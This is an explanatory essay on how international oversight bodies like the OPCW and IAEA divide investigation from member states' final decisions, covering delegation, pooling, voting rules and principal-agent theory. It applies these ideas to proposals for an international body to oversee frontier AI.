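# International oversight bodies that administer and investigate while member states keep the final decision

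## How authority is divided inside an international body

Governments that agree on common rules, such as those on chemical weapons, nuclear material or trade, usually set up a permanent international body to run them. Its staff keep records, visit sites and report what they find, but the governments mostly keep the decision on how to respond. Political scientists and international lawyers have long disputed how much of that decision governments should hand over, and proposals for a body to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, have reopened the dispute.

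Syria's case shows how an international body can investigate a member while leaving the penalty to governments. Investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the global ban on those weapons, concluded that Syrian government forces had used the nerve agent sarin and chlorine bombs in attacks between 2015 and 2018, but they could not penalize anyone. A council of governments offered Syria a chance to put matters right, according to a statement by the delegation that proposed the offer (OPCW, 2021). Syria did not take it. *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (DW) reports that in April 2021 the full membership voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to strip the country of its rights in the organization. No member had received that penalty before. *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Associated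 Press, 2026) reports that the council restored Syria's vote in July 2026, after the fall of Bashar Assad and considerable cooperation from the new government.

### Three organs and six tasks

Most international bodies have the same three organs under different names. The secretariat, a permanent staff led by a director-general, administers and investigates. The governing council, made up of representatives from some of the member governments, oversees the secretariat and makes decisions between meetings of the full membership. The full membership is every member state, meaning every government that has joined by treaty and has a vote. At the OPCW these are the Technical Secretariat, the Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties, in which 193 countries have a seat.

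The secretariat differs from the council in whose instructions its staff follow. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, treat a secretariat as independent if it has a permanent core of staff and meets at least one of three conditions: its officials hold international diplomatic status, they must swear an oath of independence, or member states must refrain from influencing them. A council delegate, by contrast, normally votes as a ministry at home directs.

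The work of an international body includes at least six tasks, and governments can assign each to a different actor. The tasks are administering the regime, which means collecting declarations and scheduling visits; investigating; drafting a proposal for what should follow; finding a breach, which is a formal judgment that the facts amount to a violation; ordering a remedy; and enforcing that order. In the Syrian case, the staff administered, investigated and named the culprit. Governments drafted the proposals and chose a penalty they could carry out themselves, withholding Syria's vote in the conference. That penalty did not remove the weapons, and the OPCW was still announcing finds of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026.

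Finding a breach and responding to it are separate steps, and months or years can pass between them. The governing council of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in June 2025. The agency's statute requires a report to the UN Security Council in such cases, as the UK government (2026) reminded the governing council. The governing council put off that report until September 2026, when it approved it by 23 votes to 3, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

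Governments give up some of these tasks much less readily than others. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) scored 34 organizations on seven tasks for each year up to 2013, on a scale from 0 to 1. An organization scores well on a task only if it has both an organ that no single government controls and powers or decisions that constrain governments. Setting the agenda averaged 0.45, interpreting the rules 0.37, enforcement 0.17 and monitoring 0.14. The low score for monitoring surprised the researchers, since one would expect governments to accept outside monitoring more readily than punishment. The scoring method must explain part of this result, because it gives higher marks for more intrusive rights of access, and an organization whose staff only compile what governments choose to report earns very little. Even so, a body whose inspectors can enter a site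 on their own authority is unusual, regardless of who votes on the results.

### Delegation and pooling

Governments give up control in two ways. They delegate when they give a task or a power to an independent body, and they pool when they decide jointly by a vote in which any one of them can lose. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, add that pooling depends on how far decisions bind members as well as on the voting rule. A government that loses a vote gives up little control if the decision does not bind members, or binds only those that later ratify it.

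Delegation and pooling carry different risks. Governments delegate mostly to avoid the work of gathering information and bargaining over every detail, but the staff may then pursue an agenda of their own. A government that pools its authority may be outvoted on something it cares about. *International Authority* (2017), a chapter from the same research project, sets out both trade-offs. The two risks also call for different protections. A veto lets a government block an unwelcome decision but not an unwelcome report. Close supervision of the staff might stop the report, but it doesn't help a government facing a hostile majority.

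The older terms "intergovernmental" and "supranational" combine the strength of the secretariat with the question of whether governments keep a veto. Ernst Haas, a founder of the study of international organization, described intergovernmental design as one in which instructed national delegates decide, usually unanimously, "aided by a central secretariat with minimal powers." Inis Claude, another founder, placed supranational organizations, which had largely freed themselves from the control of national governments, at the opposite extreme. On this scale, secretariats get stronger as governments lose the veto, so a body with intrusive inspectors and a council of governments that makes every binding decision has no obvious place. The two terms are still useful for describing who can bind a government. Governments make the binding decisions in an intergovernmental design, with or without a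 veto, while a body independent of them can do so in a supranational design.

### What 72 organizations look like

Hooghe and Marks tested whether delegation and pooling are related in 72 international organizations as they stood in 2010. For delegation, they checked whether the secretariat could take the initiative in nine areas, such as drafting the budget, proposing policy or starting proceedings to suspend a member. For pooling, they scored how far six kinds of final decision departed from unanimity, lowering the score where the decision was not fully binding or needed domestic ratification. The correlation between the two scores was 0.02, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so a secretariat's strength is almost no guide to whether member governments have kept their vetoes.

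The Andean Community, a bloc of South American states founded to build a common market, has much delegation and little pooling. Its secretariat does most of the legislative drafting, prepares the whole budget and can take a member state to the Andean Court. But the governments decide by consensus, and many of their decisions then need ratification. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping safety and marine pollution, has little delegation and much pooling. Its 300 staff do little more than provide secretarial support to committees of governments and help the council draft the budget. The governments vote by simple majority on regulations, the budget and the suspension of members that do not pay, which puts the agency in the top tenth of the sample for pooling.

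The European Union is high on both. It has the most delegation of all 72, and its governments regularly outvote one another. According to *International Authority*, losing minorities have opposed between 10 and 20 percent of EU legislation in formal votes since the Single European Act of 1986. So much of the literature is about the EU that this is probably why scholars came to think the two go together. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation is at the opposite extreme, with a score of zero on both.

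Later work softens the figure without overturning it. Hooghe and colleagues enlarged the sample to 76 organizations and counted courts and independent parliaments as well as secretariats under delegation. The correlation for 2010 then came out at 0.14, which they still call weak. (Lenz, Haftel and colleagues (2023), in *International authority*, have since extended the annual scores to 2019.)

Hooghe and Marks found that none of the 72 secretariats took the final decision on policy, the budget, appointments, suspension or accession. The larger study, which covered 1950 to 2010, found two exceptions: the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which decided the budget and some policy between 1952 and 1967, and the secretariat of the Commonwealth, which since 2004 has decided what happens to members in arrears. Governments keep the most control over suspending a member, the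 penalty Syria suffered. Suspension had the lowest average score of any decision area for both delegation and pooling.

Organizations with more members in 2010 tended both to delegate and to pool more authority. Those covering more policy areas tended to delegate more but pool less. An organization with a single task typically departed from unanimity in three or four of the six kinds of decision, while one with twenty policy areas kept unanimity in all but one. On that pattern, a single-purpose body with worldwide membership would be more likely to vote than to wait for consensus. Organizations in which one member was far more powerful than the others delegated less. These are associations across a few dozen cases, and they cannot settle what a new body would do.

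This evidence also has a gap, because inspection is not among the nine areas in which Hooghe and Marks scored secretariats. Their data show that a strong staff can coexist with governments that keep the last word, but not how often those governments let the staff investigate them. The low monitoring scores reported by Zürn and colleagues are the better guide to that.

In the disputed arrangement, governments delegate extensively but keep the final decisions. They may pool those decisions or each hold a veto, but in either case no independent official can bind them.

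### What a voting rule does to a proposal

The power that member states keep over final decisions can depend heavily on the voting rule. Under an approval rule, a proposed act takes effect only if enough members vote for it. Under an objection rule, it takes effect unless enough members vote against it. Versions of the objection rule are called reverse consensus or reverse majority in treaties and scholarship. The International Maritime Organization has used a similar procedure since 1972, presuming that a member has ratified a new rule unless that member objects within a set time. It adopted this procedure because collecting ratifications from two-thirds of the members had become increasingly difficult as membership grew.

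Suppose a governing council has 15 members, and the secretariat proposes that a member state close a site until inspectors have seen it. Only the voting rule changes from case to case. Every threshold is based on all 15 members, so under the approval rules an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The last column shows the result when 6 members vote in favor, 4 vote against and 5 abstain.

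| Rule | What it takes to act | What it takes to block | Result at 6 for, 4 against, 5 abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 15 votes for | 1 member withholds a yes | Fails |
| Two-thirds | 10 votes for | 6 members withhold a yes | Fails |
| Simple majority | 8 votes for | 8 members withhold a yes | Fails |
| Objection rule, 8 against | No votes for; 8 members refrain from objecting | 8 votes against | Takes effect |
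| Objection rule, all 15 against | No votes for; 1 member refrains from objecting | 15 votes against | Takes effect |

If the council has *n* members and an act needs *q* votes in favor, then *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it. With 15 members and a threshold of 10, 6 members can block an act. If it takes *k* objections to stop an act, the act survives whenever at least *n* − *k* + 1 members do not object.

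Simple majority and an objection rule that takes 8 votes to block a proposal give the same result when every member votes yes or no, since 8 votes in favor carry the proposal and 8 against defeat it. The results can differ only when members abstain. Governments often abstain, out of indifference or to avoid offending either side, and under an objection rule every abstention helps the proposal.

A treaty can reduce the effect of abstentions by leaving them out of the count. With 6 for and 4 against, the proposal would then win a simple majority, though it would still miss two-thirds by one vote. The decision on Syria passed only because abstentions were not counted. Of the 136 countries that took part, 87 voted in favor. That was 64 percent of participants, short of the 91 votes needed for two-thirds, but 85 percent of the 102 votes cast for or against.

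A September 2025 vote in the 15-member UN Security Council showed how much the default matters. Earlier sanctions on Iran were due to return at the end of a 30-day period unless the Council voted to stop them, so the countries that opposed their return had to find the votes. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions from returning failed, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' record of the *10,001st Meeting*.

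The voting rule also affects what a secretariat can propose. If the 15 governments are ranked from keenest to most reluctant, a draft must satisfy the fifteenth under unanimity, the tenth under a two-thirds rule, and the eighth under a simple majority. If eight objections are needed to block the draft, the eighth government need not support it, as long as it doesn't mind enough to vote against it. If all 15 must object, the keenest government can save the proposal alone. That government may well have brought the complaint, so the council's final decision becomes close to a formality. The staff have no vote under any of these five rules, but their influence grows from each rule to the next. Hooghe and Marks recount that Andrew Moravcsik made a similar point about the European Community in 1993, arguing that majority voting left each government more dependent on its fellow members and on the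 Commission, which set the agenda. Governments may choose delegation and pooling separately, but the effects of each depend on the other.

### Four positions and five questions

Four positions compete over where the line between staff and governments should run.

1. The body investigates and reports, and governments take every binding decision by voting to approve it.
2. The body proposes a measure, and the measure takes effect unless enough governments object.
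3. The body decides for itself, within limits that the treaty fixes in advance.
4. Each government regulates the activity on its own territory, and the body audits how well the governments do so.

Five questions divide the people who hold them.

- Do findings change anyone's conduct when the investigator has no power to act on them?
- What do governments actually do with the final vote when a case reaches them?
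- Can governments keep control of the staff without also shaping what the staff find?
- Could a body built on any of these lines act in time at an AI laboratory?
- Would the United States and China accept it?

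## Why governments delegate to regulators and how they keep control

Most theory about delegating to independent bodies comes from the study of domestic politics. American political scientists developed it in the 1980s, mainly to explain how Congress deals with regulatory agencies. European scholars took it up as their governments created independent regulators for telecommunications, water and competition. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues applied it to international organizations. They concluded that governments delegate abroad for much the same reasons as at home and use similar controls, which are not inherently harder to design. If they are right, people designing an international regulator can learn from the experience of national ones.

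### Reasons to delegate

The most familiar reason governments delegate to regulators is that legislators lack the expertise to write detailed rules for a technical industry or to adapt them when conditions change. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, accepts this only in part. Politicians write very detailed tax law when they want to, and a ministry can hire experts without giving them any power. The need for expertise explains why governments want advice better than it explains why they would give up a decision.

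Governments delegate partly because detailed agreements are hard to negotiate. Negotiators may agree that a dangerous activity needs limits, but agreement gets harder as the text becomes more specific and each party sees what it would have to give up. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, treats a treaty as an incomplete contract, because nobody can write down every party's obligations in every future circumstance. Governments settle the general terms and leave an independent body to fill in the rest. They may also give one body the sole right to draft proposals, because if everyone can propose, the losers of each majority vote can keep reopening the decision with new proposals.

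An international body can also supply information that governments would not believe from one another. A rival's accusation proves little, and so does a government's own assurance that it has complied. Inspectors who answer to no single government can tell all the members at once which of them have broken the rules.

Some governments delegate to escape blame. A politician who leaves an unpopular decision to an agency can deny responsibility for it. In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan use a model of elections to identify when delegation provides this plausible deniability. The same motive might lead a council of governments to let inspectors name an ally as the culprit.

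Majone thinks governments now delegate mainly to make their commitments credible. A government can promise to follow a policy for twenty years, but the next government can drop it, and everyone who relies on the promise knows that. Giving the policy to an independent regulator makes the promise easier to believe. The problem also arises between governments. If several countries agree to fine polluters heavily and each enforces the rule at home, each will be tempted to be lenient with its own firms and will suspect the others of doing so. An independent enforcer removes some of that suspicion.

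These motives call for different amounts of control. In *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002) predict that governments that want to bind themselves will delegate more power and keep weaker controls, while those that want a range of options to choose from will keep stronger controls. Much of the dispute over international oversight bodies comes from disagreement about which motive the governments have.

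### Informed agents with their own aims

Scholars call the party that grants authority the principal and the party that exercises it the agent. Hawkins and colleagues add that the principal must be able to revoke the grant. The agent usually knows more about the matter than the principal does, which makes it useful but hard to supervise. It may put in too little effort, which Hawkins and colleagues call shirking, or steer policy toward its own preferences, which they call slippage.

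They also distinguish discretion from autonomy. An agent has discretion if the principal sets a goal and leaves the method open. Its autonomy is how far it can act independently once all the principal's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

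A simple model shows when an informed but biased agent is worth having. In the model, a government must decide how many weeks to keep a site closed after an inspection. Its loss is the square of its error, so a two-week error is four times as bad as a one-week error. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) uses the same loss function for an employee who decides on an employer's behalf. The right length is equally likely to be anything from about 1.3 to 4.7 weeks, with a mean of 3 weeks and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1.

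A government that decides without information does best to order 3 weeks every time, and its average loss is the variance, 1. The inspectors know the right length, but they are more cautious and always prefer half a week extra. If the government lets them decide, every closure is half a week too long and the loss is 0.5², or 0.25. In general, the loss is *b*² when the government delegates to a fully informed agent with bias *b* and the variance *σ*² when it decides without information, so delegation is better whenever *b*² is smaller than *σ*². In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the bias can vary with the circumstances, and a principal who gives the agent full discretion loses the square of the bias in each case.

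Delegation looks worse in this example if the inspectors learn little or if their preferences are further from the government's. If their investigation removes only a fifth of the uncertainty, the government's loss from delegating is the remaining 0.8 plus 0.25 for the bias, or 1.05, and it would do slightly better to decide without an investigation. If the inspectors are well informed but a member's preferences are 1.5 weeks away from theirs, that member's loss is 2.25. One member can therefore gain from an agency that another has good reason to refuse.

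The government could instead take the inspectors' advice and keep the decision. But if it acted on their exact figures, they would add half a week to each one. The government would expect this and subtract half a week, the inspectors would add more, and the figures would no longer be informative. With these numbers, the inspectors can credibly report only whether the right closure is shorter or longer than 2 weeks. The government then orders about 1.6 or 3.4 weeks. When the right closure is exactly 2 weeks, the inspectors want 2.5, which is halfway between the two orders, so they have no reason to misreport whether the right closure is shorter or longer. The average loss is 0.5, which is half the loss from deciding without advice but twice the loss from delegating.

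Dessein (2002) proved a more general version of this result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. A principal should delegate to an agent rather than ask for its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the agent's choice typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

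This is a serious argument against designs in which staff only advise, but it depends on governments being unable to check what the staff report. Inspectors bring back samples, photographs and logs, and a government with competent scientists can examine them. The more evidence governments can verify, the less they lose by keeping the decision. The argument is strongest where the staff's conclusion rests on judgment.

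### How a proposal moves the outcome

Staff who cannot decide anything may still have considerable influence if they write the proposals. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) models a school superintendent who puts a budget to local voters and wants it to be as large as possible. The voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law, so they compare the proposal with that level, not with their ideal budget.

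The same reasoning applies to a council voting on how many inspections each site gets a year. Staff want 7. The pivotal member, whose vote decides whether a proposal passes, wants 4 and dislikes a surplus as much as a shortfall of the same size. That member will accept any number no further from 4 than the fallback.

| Inspections if the proposal fails | Most the pivotal member will accept | Outcome when staff want 7 |
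|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the pivotal member wants *m* inspections and the fallback is a lower number *q*, staff can obtain up to 2*m* − *q*. If the member wants 4 and staff want 7, a fallback of zero lets staff get all 7 even though they have no vote, because the member would rather have three too many than none. With a fallback of 4, staff cannot get more than 4. With a fallback of 6, they do best to propose nothing, since any proposal that could pass would reduce the number.

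Before 1987, Oregon school districts often faced a fallback budget of zero or very little if voters rejected the proposed one. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least as many dollars as they had spent the previous year. *The twilight of the setter?* by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

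The treaty's default rule, which applies until the council decides, may matter as much to an oversight body as its staff's formal powers. Staff have a strong bargaining position when a suspect site must stay closed until the council agrees on terms, at least if most members want the site to reopen. They have much less to bargain with if the site can operate in the meantime.

Majority voting strengthens whoever writes the proposal, as Moravcsik argued of the European Community, and rules that make the proposal hard to amend strengthen them further. Pollack gives an example from the EU in the 1990s. Under one procedure, a qualified majority of governments could adopt a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, but only a unanimous vote could amend it. The Commission could therefore propose the version it liked best among those that would pass.

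Later models differ on how strong the proposer is. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the proposer can make a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. It obtains its favorite outcome whatever the original fallback was, under a condition on preferences that often holds when there are many possible policies. The proposer is weaker in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020). When it does not know what the veto player will accept and has good reason to fear a veto, it often does best to offer a full menu and let the veto player choose.

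Secretariats that both investigate and propose have a further advantage because they influence what members believe as well as what they vote on. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) models such a proposer, who can choose what information to produce before the vote. The advantage shrinks when governments have good information of their own. Pollack found that the EU's institutions had little influence on the negotiations for the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, where governments were well informed, but warned against assuming the same of everyday EU business.

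### Seven instruments of control

Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe an agent's freedom as a "zone of discretion", equal to the powers it receives minus the controls its principals can use to shape or reverse what it does. Governments can shrink that zone with at least seven instruments, all of which have drawbacks.

The mandate is the main control that governments set in advance. It fixes what the body may regulate, which legal instruments it may use and which procedures it must follow. In the 1990s the French competition authority could not open an investigation, because the government kept that power. A narrow mandate prevents unwelcome initiatives, but it also stops the body from responding to anything its founders did not foresee. Changing the mandate later can be very hard. Pollack calls treaty revision the "nuclear option" of EU governments, because it requires unanimity and then ratification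 at home.

Governments can appoint officials whose views are close to their own, which in the model above means a small bias. Dismissal is a stronger control because the threat lasts for the whole term. The US Supreme Court restricted it in 1935, ruling that a president could not remove a member of an independent commission for disagreeing with presidential policy. Officials with secure posts may still think about their next job. Majone notes that many European commissioners expected to resume a political career at home, which made national pressure hard to resist.

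Governments can also cut the budget of a body that displeases them, though a cut may hurt work they value as much as work they dislike. The threat is weaker when different institutions control appointments and funding. In the EU, according to Thatcher and Stone Sweet, governments mostly controlled appointments to the Commission, while supranational institutions mostly controlled its budget.

Reporting duties reduce the agent's information advantage. American agencies must give reasons for their rules and back them with a written record. British utility regulators of the 1990s faced much weaker requirements, and Majone relays the complaint that they withheld basic facts, such as whether prices were reasonably related to costs. Governments can go further and, as the EU does, place committees of national officials alongside the staff, who can object while a measure is still in draft.

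A veto lets governments overturn an agency's decision after it is made. Germany's Cartel Office had more extensive powers than any other competition authority in Europe, yet the economics minister overruled it to let Daimler-Benz merge with the aerospace company MBB. The minister could act alone, but governments that hold a veto jointly must first agree to use it. If a council of 15 needs a two-thirds majority to overturn a decision, six members can keep it in place even when the other nine oppose it. Agency staff who understand this can depart somewhat from what most governments want, as long as they keep enough governments content to block a veto. *The Commission and its principals* (2009) suggests that something similar happens in EU trade policy, where answering to many governments at once strengthens the Commission.

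Judicial review differs from the other instruments because judges enforce the terms on which governments delegated, even if those governments now want something else. A court can strike down an act that exceeds the regulator's mandate, but it can also uphold one that every minister dislikes. When the Commission enforces the EU's competition rules, only the EU courts can overturn its decisions, unless the governments change the treaty.

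### Routine monitoring and complaints

Principals need to know what the agent is doing before they can use most of these controls. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways of finding out. Under "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely examine the agency's work, for instance through a standing committee. Under "fire alarm" oversight, they examine only the cases that citizens, firms or interest groups complain about.

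Patrols take a lot of work and cover a small part of what an agency does. Alarms shift most of that work to the people affected, who often know more about the case than a committee would. A legislature that holds few hearings may therefore have more control than it appears to. But it has to choose which alarms to answer. Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* examined 13 million public comments on proposed US rules and found that members of Congress responded selectively.

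Complaints are also likely to reveal excessive strictness better than excessive leniency. A company that thinks an inspector has been too strict will probably protest, but the people put at risk by an inspector who is too lenient may not find out until there is an accident. A safety body's own work therefore probably needs some routine checks in addition to complaints. The body faces the same choice when it monitors its members. It can inspect them on a schedule or wait for one government to accuse another.

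### When a veto defeats the purpose

In Majone's account of credible commitment, governments delegate to get the agent's independence, which the discussion so far has treated as a drawback they accept in exchange for its knowledge. His example is the public utility. Suppose a power plant costs $100 million to build and $5 million a year to run, and investors need $15 million a year in revenue to get their money back. Once the plant exists, its owner will keep it running for any annual revenue above $5 million. A minister could therefore cut customers' bills by almost two-thirds before an election without the plant shutting down. Investors can foresee this, so they don't build the plant.

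An independent regulator solves the problem only if the minister cannot overrule it. If the minister keeps a veto over prices, investors will judge the minister's incentives and ignore the regulator's. Some economic historians explain the rise of American utility commissions this way. Cities regulated utilities in the nineteenth century but could not commit to stable rules. Nearly thirty states created commissions between 1907 and 1922, and these historians argue that the states did so to stop cities from imposing burdens that would discourage investment.

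Governments make central banks independent for similar reasons. A government may want low inflation over ten years and still want cheap credit in the months before an election. It can commit itself and its successors to low inflation by giving control of interest rates to officials who do not share that short-term goal. In the earlier model, any difference between agent and principal was a loss, but here the government appoints the agent because of that difference.

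Majone calls such an agent a trustee. Thatcher and Stone Sweet explain that principals with an acute commitment problem give the trustee broad and lasting authority, and it can then govern the principals themselves. The same body may be a trustee for one task and an ordinary agent for another. The European Commission acts as a trustee when it enforces competition rules under its treaty powers, and more as an agent when it applies ordinary EU legislation.

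Majone has also criticized arrangements in which experts make the assessment and politicians decide. In remarks recorded by the European Commission, he argued that scientists' discretionary choices largely determine what follows, and that the Commission lacked the expertise to judge those choices. If something went wrong, it would be unclear who was responsible. He preferred to make the head of an agency answerable for the whole process. The same objection applies to a council that votes on technical findings it cannot evaluate.

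Governments have been slow to act on this advice. In the 1990s ministers in Britain, France, Germany and Spain all kept substantial powers over their supposedly independent regulators. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU legislation and found that statutory constraints on the Commission were generally more common where governments had delegated for credibility than for efficiency. This surprised him, because governments that delegate to make a credible commitment are expected to impose weaker controls. The finding is less damaging to the trustee account if the constraints define the Commission's task closely without letting ministers reverse its decisions, since a trustee can work under tight rules.

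Critics' stronger objection to the trustee model is that if governments cannot overrule or easily dismiss an official, they need another way to tell whether the official is doing the job. They can judge a central bank with an inflation target fairly well, because anyone can compare the published inflation rate with the target. They can judge a utility regulator if it publishes prices and costs. The goal also has to be narrow, because an official who must balance safety against economic growth and national security is making political choices, and governments cannot pass on their democratic legitimacy along with the power to make those choices. Majone accepts that this loss of legitimacy can be the greatest drawback of delegation, but he would address it with published reasons and judicial review instead of reducing officials' independence.

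Safety regulation meets the condition less well than monetary policy does. Skogstad (2008) found that the two models conflicted in the EU's regulation of genetically modified organisms. People expected regulators to answer to elected governments, but trustee principles had become dominant, while scientists still disagreed about whether the organisms were safe for the environment.

AI safety has no agreed measure comparable to the inflation rate. Inspectors can count the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), but a better training method can produce a more dangerous model from the same amount. They can count accidents, but the worst ones should be rare, and several years without one could reflect good regulation or luck. Test results depend on which tests the regulator chooses, and experts may disagree about that choice. A trustee could reasonably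 decide whether a training run exceeded a fixed limit or whether a laboratory refused entry to inspectors, but the case for letting it decide whether a model is safe enough to release is much weaker.

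## First position: the body investigates and governments decide

Under the first position, the body's staff investigate and governments vote on what to do next. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked this way since 1957, and many proposals for an AI oversight body use it as a model.

### The case for keeping the decision with governments

Countries that impose sanctions or use military force bear the consequences. Their exporters lose customers, their soldiers may die, and a government that chooses badly can lose the next election, a risk that a director-general doesn't face. An international body also has no army or customs service. When the UN Security Council orders sanctions, each member state has to put them into effect at home and report back, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

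The right response also depends on questions that inspectors know little about. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but any party can leave on 90 days' notice. North Korea did so in 2003, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Governments considering a penalty must guess whether it would bring the offender back into compliance or drive it out of the treaty. This partly answers Majone's complaint that politicians vote on assessments they cannot evaluate, because choosing a response is mostly a matter of diplomacy.

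Defenders also expect governments to admit inspectors more readily if the inspectors cannot punish them. The nuclear agency's history fits this expectation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) recounts that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that governments took until the early 1970s to agree on a model for wider inspections. By 2024, 182 states had signed comprehensive agreements, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

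However, nobody can know how that history would have gone if the inspectors had been able to impose penalties, and fear of punishment is only one reason to refuse inspectors entry. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. An AI company could have the same fear even if inspectors had no power to punish anyone.

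Inspectors may also be more credible if they have no say in penalties. An official who has recommended sanctions has a reason to want the evidence to support them, and a government that opposes sanctions has a reason to dispute the evidence. If staff report only what they found and where, a government can accept the facts and still vote against punishment. This argument is strongest for measurements that others can check, and weaker when staff must judge whether an activity is too dangerous to continue, because that judgment already decides much of the policy.

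### How the nuclear agency handles a suspected breach

Joining the IAEA does not by itself open a country to inspection. Under the IAEA Statute, the agency applies safeguards to projects it supports and, when the governments concerned ask, to other activities. The NPT fills most of this gap by requiring its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, and the agency's Board of Governors approves it.

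The state then declares its nuclear material and facilities and keeps accounts of what it holds. The agency's staff can examine the design of a facility, demand operating records and send inspectors to compare the accounts with the material. Where an agreement applies, the Statute gives inspectors a right of access "at all times to all places and data" they need, and to anyone who works with the material. The agency chooses the inspectors after consulting the state, and the Board does not vote on each visit. The state may send officials to accompany the inspectors, as long as this does not slow the inspectors down.

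In practice this access is limited, because the standard agreement directs routine inspections to places where the state has declared material, and a government that builds a secret plant will not declare it. The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement, gives inspectors more information and lets them visit other locations, which helps them look for undeclared work. But it is voluntary, and Rost objects that the states causing the most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections.

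The Statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance they find to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.

The Board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 of them for being among the most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their region. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Finding a breach requires two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members, to be present and a simple majority of those voting for or against, which is 18 votes if all 35 take sides. When the Board voted to report Iran in September 2026, eight members abstained, according to Al-Monitor (2026), so 14 of the 26 votes for or against would have been enough.

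Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute makes inspectors responsible for determining whether a state has complied, but the state is accountable only for non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred." For example, in a June 2026 resolution, the Board cited an earlier report by the Director General for the facts about Iran, but the Board itself stated that those facts "constitute non-compliance" (IAEA, 2026).

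After a finding, the Board must call on the state to correct the breach at once and report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can take the last steps of this process together or one at a time. The Statute sets no deadline for the report, so the Board was able to delay its report on Iran for 15 months. Findings are rare. The VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research center in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year.

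The agency has a few penalties of its own. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator. These measures may worry a country that relies on the agency's help, but they have little effect on one with its own nuclear industry. Only the Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto the decision.

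| Step | Who acts | Vote required | Can one government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement | The state and the Board | Simple majority of the Board | Yes, the state concerned |
| Inspection and report | Staff | None | Not lawfully, once it has agreed to the access |
| Finding of non-compliance | Board | Simple majority | No |
| Referral to the Security Council | Board | Simple majority | No |
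| Loss of assistance | Board | Simple majority | No |
| Suspension of membership | General Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Two-thirds | No |
| Sanctions or force | Security Council | 9 of 15 members, with no veto | Yes, any permanent member |

A single government can therefore stop the process at the beginning, by refusing an agreement, or at the end, if it has a veto, but not in between. Defenders of the first position consider this a strength of the design. A veto in the Security Council can protect an ally from UN sanctions, but the Board's finding still stands, and other governments can impose their own sanctions based on it.

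The Statute also limits any one government's influence over the staff. The Director General works under the Board's control, but neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from anyone outside the agency. Members also promise not to try to influence them. A government that wants to direct the staff must first win a majority on the Board.

### From the nuclear agency to AI

In mid-2023, some academics, companies, governments and public figures, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, called for an "IAEA for AI." Belfield concedes that nobody offered a substantive proposal at the time. That October, the Secretary-General convened an advisory body and asked it to consider, among other things, a new international agency.

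In its final report, published by the United Nations in September 2024, the advisory body recommended, for the time being, against creating an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers. Its members concluded that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. They proposed lighter arrangements instead, including a scientific panel and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

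They did not rule out an agency later. Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They admitted that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. The functions they listed for such an agency included setting safety standards, investigating incidents, verifying compliance and reporting serious breaches, all of which a body with no power to punish could do.

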